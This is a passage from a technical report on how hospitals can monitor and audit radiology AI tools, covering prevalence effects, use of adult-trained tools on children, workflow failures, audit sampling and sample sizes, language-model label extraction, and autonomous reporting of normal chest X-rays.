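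Scaringi and colleagues blame the difference in prevalence, which was 4.1% at the hospital and 45.0–62.2% in the manufacturer's data. Their explanation is consistent with the arithmetic, since the sensitivity and specificity measured at the hospital would give a positive predictive value of 91–95% at the manufacturer's prevalence. Their claim that sensitivity was higher than the manufacturer's figure has much weaker support, because finding two occlusions out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 16%.

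The radiologists weren't obviously wrong, either. Two thirds of the alerts they saw were false, and they noticed this. The manufacturer's figure was misleading because it described a different mix of patients. On the other hand, four false alerts in 27 days is a small burden for a tool that might catch a stroke. A hospital that had worked out the expected share of false alerts beforehand might have kept the tool. Scaringi and colleagues recommend giving radiologists figures based on a prevalence similar to that among their own patients.

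That prevalence depends heavily on who selects the patients. Olivé-Gadea, Mayol and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of pre-test probability on AI-LVO detection*, collected 87 groups of patients with suspected stroke from 80 studies. Median prevalence of large vessel occlusion was 84% where stroke specialists strongly suspected one, 35% where ambulance crews had used a severity scale, and 19% among all suspected strokes in hospital. They calculated that, across eight commercial tools, between 0.7% and 2.3% of positive results would be false in the specialists' group, against 17–54% in the groups not selected by severity.

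These projections assume that a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every group, but they show how a hospital could make a useful tool irritating just by letting more doctors order the scan. The hospital would see more examinations and a smaller share of reports would be positive, while a check of the images would find no fault.

### Children and tools made for adults

Sensitivity and specificity often change when patients differ from those in the training data. The evidence is clearest for children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied AI trained on adults to children without adapting it. All but two reported that it performed worse, and it consistently performed worst in children aged two or under.

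Some of the loss comes from the disease looking different. In one of the reviewed studies, Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two lung-nodule detectors, allowing each two false positives per scan. One detector's sensitivity fell from 83.9% in adults to 68.4% in children, and the other's from 95.5% to 53.1%. The nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults. A hospital that chose between the detectors using the adult results would therefore have picked the less sensitive one for children.

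Differences in anatomy can also cause failures. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) describes models trained on adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. Among healthy children under 11, the models raised more false alarms the younger the child was. Matching the contrast of the children's images to that of adult images did not solve the problem, so a hospital that checked only for differences in how the images were acquired would have missed the cause.

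A new threshold may not be enough either. Shin and colleagues (2024) tested adult chest X-ray software on children and found AUCs of 0.973–0.996 for four abnormalities. Yet its sensitivity for pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, was 0.5 in children aged two or under, and thresholds chosen for children raised this only to 0.6. The AUCs covered children of all ages, and too few were that young to affect the results much.

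Some tools built for adults perform about as well in children. One that judges thyroid nodules on ultrasound had an AUC of 0.913–0.929 in children, close to its adult results. In the review, software trained on adults also outlined organs in the head and neck about as well in children, as long as the children lay in a standard position. Age alone doesn't determine whether a tool will work, so a hospital needs evidence for the particular tool and age group.

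Product labels often don't make clear whether a tool suits children. *Safe for kids?* (2025) reviewed 213 radiology AI devices. Laborie and colleagues report that only four were clearly labelled for children, and the Royal College of Radiologists reports that suitability for children was unclear for 41%. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) found that 4.4% of AI devices on the US market, across all of medicine, had labels specifically covering ages 0 to 17. Even a device labelled for children may not have been tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 28 of 149 devices with paediatric labels had validation data that included children. The College advises hospitals to have the vendor confirm in writing which patients the tool suits.

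The risk of an adult tool processing a child's scan is greatest outside children's hospitals. The American College of Radiology (ACR) warned in *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022) that every imaging triage tool the FDA had cleared by then was for adults only. Just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals, according to ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022). The rest took place elsewhere, where adult tools are more likely to be running and children's scans may share a worklist with adults'.

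### Age, ethnicity and other diseases in adults

Adult patients also differ between hospitals in ways that affect an AI tool. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) reports 46 false positives from a tool for detecting bleeding in the head after an injury. Of these, 16 came from calcium deposits, nine from beam hardening (an artefact that dense bone can cause) and seven from tumours. A hospital with a brain-tumour clinic would probably get more false positives than one without, even with the same scanner. The tool also missed 11 bleeds, ten of them in a low-severity grade, so its sensitivity would depend on how badly injured a hospital's patients are.

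In breast screening, the proportion of women attending for the first time can affect how an AI's recall rate compares with a human reader's. In the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, while the first human reader recalled 11.8%. For women who had attended before, and so had earlier images for comparison, the study's totals imply recall rates of about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the first human reader.

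First-time attenders made up 14% of the women. If their share rose to 30% and nothing else changed, the human recall rate would go from 5.5% to 6.7% and the AI's from 6.5% to 6.6%. The gap would almost disappear, and a manager might think the AI had become more selective. A service that sets its threshold by the human recall rate, as the London sites did, should compare the two rates separately for first-time and returning women.

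Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparity by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but could say little about small groups. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference. At the study's overall cancer rate, that group would contain about 20 cancers. A single hospital won't have enough cancers to settle whether the AI is less sensitive in small groups, since a study of 116,000 women didn't, but it can compare recall rates between groups, which needs far fewer women.

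### When the model recognises the hospital

A network can also learn to identify where an image came from and use this to predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks identified which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on both could therefore score well partly by recognising the source. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but 0.815 at a third, in Indiana.

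The same kind of shortcut could work inside one hospital. Radiographers often take a portable X-ray machine to inpatients who are too ill to move, and its images look different from those of a fixed machine. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines to X-ray 1,000 inpatients, 300 of whom have pneumonia, and fixed machines to X-ray 1,000 outpatients, 20 of whom have it. A model that based its scores only on the type of machine would give every inpatient a high score and every outpatient a low one, and its AUC would be 0.76.

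Within either group, though, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The hospital can detect the shortcut by calculating the AUC separately for inpatients and outpatients, or for each type of machine. Awais and Rehman recommend breaking results down by care setting, scanner and patient group because an average can hide poor performance in one of them.

### Setting a threshold for tuberculosis

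The World Health Organization (WHO) expects tuberculosis screening programmes to calibrate software locally. In 2021, it recommended that programmes could use software instead of human readers to screen chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over. It also published a toolkit to help programmes set the software's threshold for their own population.

In tuberculosis screening, the X-ray selects people for a sputum test rather than confirming the disease, and the best threshold for the AI's score depends partly on how many tests the programme can afford. Scars from earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease and raise the score. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have tuberculosis. At 80% specificity, 1,980 people without the disease will need a sputum test. In a district where scarring lowers specificity to 60% at the same threshold, 3,960 will need one. That district may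 have to raise its threshold, and so miss more cases, or find money for more tests.

To choose a threshold sensibly, a programme needs sputum results from people with low AI scores as well as high ones. If it tests only the people the AI flags, it can calculate the positive predictive value but not the number of cases that fall below the threshold.

WHO's age limit also matters. A review covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* (2026) warns radiologists not to assume that tools developed for adults will work safely in children. A programme that wants to screen children under 15 should therefore ask whether its tool can recognise the disease in them at all before considering a new threshold.

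### When the wrong images reach the AI, or none do

Workflow failures can occur even when the AI suits the patients. They usually appear in the hospital's records, but often not in the accuracy figures.

| Failure | Trace in the data | Measure that can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| The right series never reaches the AI | Eligible examinations in the PACS without an AI run | Sensitivity and specificity of completed runs |
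| The AI receives the wrong series | An unexpected series name, slice count or contrast phase | Technical failure rate and specificity |
| The AI analyses ineligible patients | Ages or body parts outside the approved use | Overall sensitivity |
| The result arrives after the report | An AI timestamp later than the report's | Every measure of diagnostic accuracy |
| Staff assume the AI has triaged an examination it never received | Long waits among examinations without an AI run | AI accuracy and average reporting time |

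When series don't reach the AI, it can miss many patients without any drop in its measured accuracy. Suppose 200 patients have a clot, but a routing rule fails to send 50 of their scans to the AI. This can happen when someone renames a series, which stopped a tool at the Mayo Clinic. If the AI flags 135 of the other 150 patients, the sensitivity calculated from its log is 90%, but it has flagged only 67.5% of the hospital's patients with clots.

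*Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023) reports accuracy only for the 432 of 435 head CTs that the AI completed. Three missing scans hardly matter, and the researchers knew about them because they had started from a full list of consecutive patients. A hospital that starts from the AI's log has no such list. The Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to get failure rates from the vendor, which is useful, but a vendor can't count scans that never arrived, so the hospital has to count eligible examinations in its own PACS.

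Sending the AI the wrong series is harder to spot because the run completes normally. If a tool for pulmonary embolism receives the images from before the contrast injection, the clots will be almost invisible, so the tool will probably flag very few scans and its specificity will look excellent. A drop in the flag rate may reveal the problem, but not if only one of several scanners sends the wrong series. The more reliable check is to record which series the AI analysed and compare it with the one the manufacturer specifies.

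An AI tool can receive scans from patients it wasn't meant for if the routing rule ignores age. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* (2026) warns that centres treating both adults and children could accidentally run an adult bleed-detection tool on a child's head CT, and so falsely alarm or reassure the doctors. Overall sensitivity would barely change. For example, if the tool finds 900 of 1,000 bleeds in adults and five of ten in children, its combined sensitivity is 89.6%, compared with 90% for adults alone. A list of the patients' ages would reveal the error on the first day, before the AI had missed anything.

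A correct result can also come too late. In the London screening test, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI typically finished its reading 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, though a quarter of results took longer than 37.6 minutes. This was fast enough for screening, where the first human reading typically came about two days later. In an emergency department, where a radiologist might finish the report within half an hour, the same delay could make many results useless. An audit that compares AI results with reports afterwards would still count late but correct results as successes. The hospital should instead measure how many results arrive before the radiologist opens the examination.

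The last failure in the table differs from automation bias because it involves no AI result. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists illustrates it with a case that it introduces as hypothetical but later calls an anonymised clinical example. A general hospital uses AI to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the reading list. A child with a bleed has a scan, but the tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise it. The radiographer notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will flag the scan. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later.

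Before the hospital had the AI, the radiographer might well have phoned someone about the child's scan. The tool has therefore made care less safe for a patient it was never meant to assess. The AI's sensitivity doesn't change, because it didn't analyse that scan.

When only adults go through AI triage, average reporting time could improve while children wait longer. Suppose 95 adults and five children have scans, and all used to wait 60 minutes for a report. After the AI arrives, the adults wait 45 minutes and the children 180. The average falls to about 52 minutes while the children's wait triples. ACR recommends that hospitals using adult-only triage check children's reporting times separately and make sure radiologists and technologists know that the AI triages only adults.

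In the College's illustration, the hospital keeps the AI for adults and moves every child's head CT to the top of the list, whether or not it looks abnormal. This is a sensible fix, but it moves other patients down the list. Researchers have begun testing an adult tool for bleeding on patients aged 6 to 17. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Sammer, who chairs ACR's paediatric AI group, asked what wider use would mean for patients the AI does not triage. A hospital can measure the effect by comparing waiting times before and after the change for every group on the list, including patients whose scans the AI does not analyse.

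## How can a hospital audit the AI against reports and later diagnoses?

To check whether the AI's outputs are correct, a hospital has to compare them with a reference standard. Routing logs and waiting times can show only that the AI received the right scan and returned a result in time. Most audits start with the radiologist's report, which is available for nearly every examination within days, and correct it with expert review, pathology or later diagnoses where possible.

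### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists gives a worked audit protocol for a tool that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and hospitals can adapt the protocol to other conditions. The hospital first audits the tool in shadow mode, then repeats the audit once clinicians can see the AI's results.

In a simple audit, staff collect every X-ray the AI flagged over a set period and check the image and the report to decide whether each flag was right. They also read the notes emergency doctors wrote before the report arrived, because a flag adds little if the doctor had already recognised the pneumothorax.

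The in-depth version also covers X-rays that the AI did not flag. A keyword search or language-processing software picks out reports that mention a pneumothorax and ignores phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Staff then match the reports to the AI's results and put each X-ray into one of four classes:

- True positive: the AI and the report agree that there is a pneumothorax.
- True negative: they agree that there is none.
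- False positive: the AI flags a pneumothorax that the report does not confirm.
- False negative: the AI misses a pneumothorax that the report describes.

Where the two differ, staff review the case, ideally with an expert radiologist deciding who was right.

Suppose a hospital audits 10,000 X-rays in shadow mode, and 200 of them show a pneumothorax. The AI and the radiologists both find 158 of these, the AI alone finds 22, the radiologists alone find 12, and both miss the other eight. The AI also flags 196 patients without a pneumothorax, while the radiologists make no false diagnoses.

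| | AI matched to reports | After expert review of discrepancies | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 158 | 180 | 180 |
| False negatives | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| False positives | 218 | 196 | 196 |
| True negatives | 9,612 | 9,612 | 9,604 |
| Sensitivity | 92.9% | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 42.0% | 47.9% | 47.9% |

The experts have to look at only 230 X-rays. Their review corrects the positive predictive value if the hospital then stops counting the 22 extra cases as false positives. The College's definitions would still count them that way, even though they are the AI's most useful findings. The estimated sensitivity is still too high because nobody has rechecked the eight X-rays that both the AI and the radiologists got wrong.

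The shadow phase also gives the enhanced detection rate, which estimates how much the AI could add to the radiologists' work:

Enhanced detection rate = additional true cases found by the AI / all confirmed cases

Here the rate is 22 / 192, or 11.5%. The College also describes the rate in words as the proportion of missed cases that the AI could have flagged, which is a different quantity. The AI flagged 22 of the 30 cases the radiologists missed, or 73%. But a hospital that reviews only discrepancies can't calculate this proportion. It would always get 100%, because the only missed cases it knows about are the ones the AI flagged. The formula is therefore the better definition.

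The formula still gives only an upper limit on the benefit, because it assumes radiologists would accept every correct flag. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model of radiologists working with AI and described it as idealised. To achieve the full benefit in the example, radiologists would have to recognise the 22 real cases among 218 flags they had not confirmed on their own.

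The College suggests comparing how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax before and after the AI goes live. This comparison needs a large number of X-rays. If radiologists reported 170 cases in 10,000 X-rays before the AI and 190 in the next 10,000, the difference of 20 would be about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A change in referrals could also explain it.

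### Which examinations to re-read

The choice of examinations determines which measures an audit can estimate.

| What experts re-read | What the hospital can estimate | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| AI-positive examinations | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
| Discrepancies between AI and report | Which of the two was right when they differed | Errors that both made |
| Discrepancies plus random samples of agreed negatives and agreed positives | Sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of error | Disease that experts can't see either |
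| A random sample of all examinations | The same, without any need for reports | The same, and the sample contains few diseased patients |

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, evaluated a commercial Aidoc tool that detects bleeding in the head. It flagged 13,569 of 332,809 head CTs from 37 US practices. Radiologists then re-read 200 scans, which were chosen at random from the flagged ones, according to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study. A sample of 200 can estimate the positive predictive value to within about seven percentage points, but this one can't show how many bleeds the tool missed in the other 319,240 scans. Missing a bleed in one of every thousand of those scans would affect 319 patients.

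Reviewing scans where the AI and the report differ is efficient, and many published evaluations rely on it. Diagnostic Imaging's *Prospective CT Study Adjunctive AI Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhages* describes an evaluation whose researchers acknowledged that they had mainly re-examined such scans.

Looking for shared misses is more reliable than estimating their number from the discrepancies, because the estimate assumes that the AI and the radiologists miss cases independently. Misses are rarely independent, since a very small pneumothorax is hard for both to see. In the pneumothorax example, the estimate would be 22 × 12 / 158, or about two shared misses, but the actual number was eight.

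To find shared misses, the hospital has to re-read a large random sample of the X-rays that the AI and the radiologist both called negative. If experts re-read 500 of the 9,612 agreed negatives and find no pneumothorax, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 / 500, or 0.6%. That would mean up to 58 missed cases and a sensitivity as low as 72%. If they re-read 3,000 and found none, the lower limit on sensitivity would be about 89%.

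A hospital that can see the AI's scores can look for shared misses with fewer re-reads. These misses are probably more common among X-rays that scored just below the operating threshold, so experts can re-read a larger share of those and a smaller share of the rest. To estimate the total, the hospital has to divide the number of misses found in each group by the share of that group the experts re-read.

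### How many cases an audit needs

Even with the right sampling plan, an audit may contain too few diseased patients to detect a fall in sensitivity. The number needed depends on the size of the fall and on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the hospital accepts. For a comparison with a fixed baseline, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

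Here n is the number of patients with confirmed disease, p₀ the baseline sensitivity and p₁ the lower sensitivity that the hospital wants to detect. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs 69 patients with confirmed disease.

A hospital with 1,000 examinations a month and 2% prevalence sees about 20 diseased patients a month, so it needs about three and a half months to collect 70. In that time, a tool with 80% sensitivity will miss about 14 of them, compared with seven at the baseline sensitivity of 90%.

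| What the hospital wants to detect | Diseased patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 80%, against a fixed baseline | 69 | 3.5 months |
| The same fall on one of five equally busy scanners | 69 | 17 months |
| A fall from 90% to 85% | 253 | 13 months |
| A fall from 90% to 80%, when the baseline is also a local estimate | 157 before and 157 after | 8 months each |

The last row is often the realistic one, because a baseline that the hospital has measured itself has a margin of error too.

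In their position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should decide in advance how large a fall in performance they will tolerate, then test whether the actual fall exceeds it. They say clinicians now check performance manually and only sporadically. Setting the limit beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away, but also requires more data. If a hospital tolerates a five-point fall from 90% sensitivity, it needs about 342 patients with the disease to detect that a tool whose sensitivity is now 80% has passed the limit. At 20 such patients a month, that takes about 17 months.

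Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests five scanners separately at the 5% level and none of them has a problem, the chance of at least one alarm is 23%. Repeating a test every month has a similar effect. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many tests, although stricter limits generally make a real fall in performance take longer to detect.

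The College lets each hospital choose its sample sizes. Its example of a worrying result is a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. That rise could well be due to chance if each audit covers 100 examinations (from three cases to eight), but almost certainly isn't if each covers 500 (from 15 to 40).

### Using language models to read the reports

Staff can't read tens of thousands of reports, so researchers have begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to extract the diagnosis from each one. In an early example, *Beyond FDA Clearance* (Dapamede, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to evaluate two commercial tools on about 23,600 CT scans. Later studies have been larger and have described the errors in more detail.

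*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models for checking a commercial Viz.ai tool that detects bleeding in the head. The tool had processed 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals and flagged 4.9% of them. Each language model received only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of the report, and classified whether it described a bleed. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions, mostly those where the tool's result differed from the language models' consensus.

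The radiologists could not classify 236 of these impressions, or 14%, because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete. For instance, an impression that says only "no change" is unclear to anyone who doesn't know what the last scan showed. On the remaining 1,490, the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 85% of the reported bleeds and had a specificity of 72%. The models often mistook a bruise on the scalp for a bleed inside the skull. Error rates would be lower on ordinary reports, because the researchers chose difficult ones. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but no model can recover information that the radiologist left out of the impression.

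Rohren and colleagues had better results with ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Flanders and colleagues report that radiologists checked 200 of the reports and found one false negative and no ambiguous reports. But the radiology AI had flagged all of those scans as positive, so the sample included relatively few reports without a bleed, in which the language model could have wrongly identified one.

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of language models is a more reliable judge than a single model. Part of their evidence is that the Viz.ai tool agreed more with the groups' verdicts than with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agreement was between 0.556 and 0.571 with the groups and 0.522 with GPT-4o, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of language model can therefore change how accurate the same tool appears. However, the higher agreement doesn't show that the groups read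 the reports more accurately, because a judge can agree with the tool when both are wrong.

### How extraction errors distort the audit

A small error rate in reading the reports can cause a large error in the audit when disease is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this with 10,000 artificial cases. With 10% prevalence and a diagnostic tool that made no errors at all, a language model with perfect sensitivity but only 90% specificity made the tool's sensitivity look like 53%. (The abstract links the 53% to a specificity of 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both support 90%.)

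Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease. The language model labels all 1,000 as diseased, along with 900 healthy patients. The tool correctly flags only the 1,000, but the audit counts the other 900 as misses, so the measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900, or about 53%.

The effect is stronger at the 2% prevalence in the pneumothorax example. Suppose every report is correct, the language model identifies every positive report, and the AI has a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

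| Specificity of the language model | Patients it labels as diseased | Measured sensitivity of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 210 | 86% |
| 99% | 298 | 61% |
| 95% | 690 | 28% |

Even with a language model that is 99% specific, the audit would suggest that the AI misses nearly four in ten cases. Few tests of a language model are large enough to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract findings from 52,719 head CT reports after testing it on 100 that radiologists had labelled. Even a perfect result on 100 reports is compatible with an error rate of 3%. Rohren and colleagues ran a stronger test, with 1,000 labelled reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*.

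Most of these errors are easy to find because they appear in the audit as discrepancies. In the row for 99%, the AI appears to have missed 116 cases, but only 20 are real misses and the other 96 are language model errors. A member of staff can read 116 reports in a few hours, without opening the images. The opposite error is harder to spot, because if the AI misses a bleed and the language model overlooks it in the report, the case looks like an agreed negative.

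A language model can also help by marking the reports it is unsure about. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran, 2026) tested this on CT reports about narrowed heart arteries. The model's uncertainty helped identify errors it had made in extracting information from the reports, so it can help staff decide which reports to check. It did not help identify arteries where the CT result disagreed with later invasive angiography, in which a doctor injects contrast through a tube in the artery.

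The College says that hospitals that only want to follow a trend may not need experts to settle every case, as long as they use the same method each time. This is reasonable for a rough check, but the method's error can change with prevalence. If prevalence fell from 2% to 1%, the AI's measured sensitivity in the audit with the 99% specific language model would fall from 61% to 46%, even though the AI had not changed.

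The method may also change without the hospital's knowledge, because a supplier can update the language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses language models that judge other clinical AI systems, recommends regularly re-scoring a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases to detect changes in the judging model. Clinicians should also review new cases, because the fixed set can't show whether the model still works on current patients.

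### When radiologists have seen the AI's answer

In live use, unlike in shadow mode, the AI can influence the report, so the report is no longer an independent reference. Flanders and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because the radiologists could see the tool's results while they dictated. This problem is usually called incorporation bias, meaning that the result under test has become part of the reference standard.

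Suppose the AI in the pneumothorax example goes live and the next 10,000 X-rays are just like the last. The radiologists now accept the AI's flags on 20 of the 22 real cases that they would have missed without it. But they also accept 40 of the 196 false flags, and they dismiss four of the 12 cases that the AI misses because the absence of a flag reassures them.

| | Shadow mode | Live use |
|---|---|---|
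| AI and report both positive | 158 | 218 |
| Only the AI positive | 218 | 158 |
| Only the report positive | 12 | 8 |
| Disagreement rate | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Apparent sensitivity of the AI | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 42.0% | 58.0% |

The AI seems to have improved on every measure, but it hasn't changed, and its true sensitivity is still 90%. The radiologists now find 186 real cases instead of 170, but they also report 40 that don't exist. Reviewing the discrepancies would not reveal those 40, because the AI and the report agree on them.

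Contamination can also hide a real decline. If a scanner upgrade makes the AI miss more cases, and radiologists trust its negative results, they will miss some of the same cases. The audit then counts these as agreed negatives, so it is least reliable when the AI's performance has dropped.

When a tool predicts illness, treatment can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can happen with a warning system for septic shock, if a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never goes into shock. Treatment does not have this effect when a pneumothorax is already visible on the X-ray. It could affect a tool that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer, if she has preventive treatment because of her score.

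Their example also suggests that contamination changes over time. Clinicians' use of the sepsis alerts depended on their earlier experience with them, and the researchers who studied the system expected trust to keep changing. If radiologists come to trust an imaging tool more, the disagreement rate will fall for that reason alone, and a hospital could easily mistake the fall for an improvement in the AI.

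### Which references can the AI not influence?

The most direct remedy is to have a radiologist re-read the images without seeing the AI's result, as in the study by Rohren and colleagues. The hospital should also hide the original report from this radiologist, because the AI may have influenced it. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) took as its reference for 2,960 head CTs a consensus between the original report and an additional reading by a radiologist. This method can correct many human errors, but in live use the AI's influence on the report would carry over into the consensus.

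Blinded re-reading takes radiologists' time, so hospitals can usually do it only for a sample. A second AI tool could check every examination for shared errors. Järlevi and colleagues ran three commercial tools on the same 4,027 consecutive head CTs. A hospital that did the same could ask experts to review any scan where one tool's result differed from the others. Flanders and colleagues consider this approach ideal but too expensive. Tools trained on similar images may also make the same mistakes.

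A hospital may already have a cheaper source of independent reports in the examinations where the radiologist finished the report before the AI's result arrived. The AI could not have influenced those reports, so they allow a fair comparison. The hospital has to check that these examinations are typical, because radiologists may finish easy or very urgent ones first. If too few results are late, the hospital could hide the AI's output for a small random share of examinations. That gives a cleaner comparison, but those patients lose whatever benefit the AI provides.

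Pathology does not depend on what the radiologist saw, but the AI can still influence who has a biopsy or any other follow-up test. Suppose 100 patients have a narrowed heart artery and the AI flags 80 of them. If doctors send 80% of the flagged patients for invasive angiography but only 10% of the others, angiography will confirm 64 flagged cases and two unflagged ones. The AI's sensitivity would appear to be 97% (64 of 66) instead of 80%. To avoid this, the hospital would need follow-up information on unflagged patients too, for instance from later scans, hospital admissions or a cancer registry.

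Interval cancers are particularly useful in breast screening because they can include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and their diagnosis does not depend on the AI's output. But not every interval cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram, so experts have to review that mammogram to decide whether the cancer could have been seen. There are also few interval cancers, and the hospital has to wait a year or more for them to be diagnosed.

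Pneumothorax has no equivalent of a biopsy, and a small one can heal without anyone noticing. A CT scan soon after the X-ray can confirm or rule out a pneumothorax for some patients, but doctors mostly order CT for those who are badly injured or whose X-ray is unclear. For the rest, blinded expert reading of the X-ray is about the best reference available.

### Auditing X-rays that no radiologist reports

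Some companies want their AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit was the first to receive European approval (a class IIb CE mark) for a tool that does this. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that UK law currently prohibits it because a human has to sign off every report. They think autonomous reporting could reduce delays, since about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

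Auditing an AI tool is difficult when no radiologist reads the X-rays it calls normal, because the hospital has no reports to compare with the AI's output. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of these X-rays. They doubt that hospitals can rely on staff to report errors they notice, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

The more cases the hospital selects, the sooner it would notice a problem. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which thresholds set for autonomous use gave sensitivities above 99% but specificities of 28–67%. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, 30% of them abnormal, and its tool has 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The tool would report 17,650 X-rays (35% of the total) as normal, and 150 of those would be abnormal.

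The AI then misses an abnormality in 0.85% of the X-rays it reports as normal. By the same formula as before, the hospital would need to check about 935 of these X-rays to detect a doubling of that rate. If radiologists check 5% of them, this takes a little over a year, during which the tool could miss about 300 abnormal X-rays instead of 150. To detect the doubling within a month, they would have to check nearly two thirds, and the hospital would lose most of the time it had hoped to save.

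The hospital can keep these readings blind by mixing the selected X-rays, unmarked, into the ordinary reading list. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some normal X-rays anyway, because people who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like. The audit X-rays could serve this purpose too. Nash and colleagues also propose that trainees read some of the X-rays the AI labelled normal for practice, although in an audit an experienced radiologist would need to confirm any error a trainee found.

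The hospital also has to decide what counts as an error. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Some studies count old scars and other harmless findings as abnormal, and others do not. If the manufacturer counts these findings as normal and the auditing radiologist counts them as abnormal, the audit will record many misses that would not have affected any patient. It therefore helps to grade each miss by whether it would have changed the patient's care.

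A patient can also need more tests even though the X-ray is normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan. A radiologist who knew the history might recommend one, but an AI that analyses only the image would not. If auditors checked only whether the X-ray was normal, they would count the AI's report as correct. The auditing radiologist should therefore see the original request as well as the image, and the hospital should check whether patients whose X-rays the AI reported as normal are later diagnosed with lung cancer.

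## What can a hospital detect without knowing the diagnosis?

A hospital can take months to collect enough patients with the disease for an audit. In the meantime, software can compare the header fields, pixels and AI output from each day's images with those from earlier examinations. These comparisons are good at detecting changes but much worse at showing whether the AI has become less accurate.

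### Image headers

In the simplest check, which needs no statistics, the hospital lists the scanner models, software versions, reconstruction kernels and series names that the AI has already handled there. Software then reports the first image with a value that isn't on the list. For numerical fields such as slice thickness, tube voltage and patient age, it reports values outside the earlier range. At NHS Grampian, new mammography software roughly tripled the AI's recall rate. The image headers contained the software's version number, so this check could have raised an alarm on the day of the first upgrade.

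A chi-squared test can detect a change in proportions, such as a rise in the share of portable X-rays, which a list of known values can't reveal. Suppose 20% of a hospital's chest X-rays used to be anteroposterior (AP) views, in which the beam enters from the front, as it usually does with a portable machine. In the other 80%, the beam entered from the back. Among 1,000 new X-rays, the hospital expects 200 AP views and 800 others but finds 240 and 760. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds the results, which gives 40²/200 + 40²/800 = 10. If the proportions hadn't changed, the total would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

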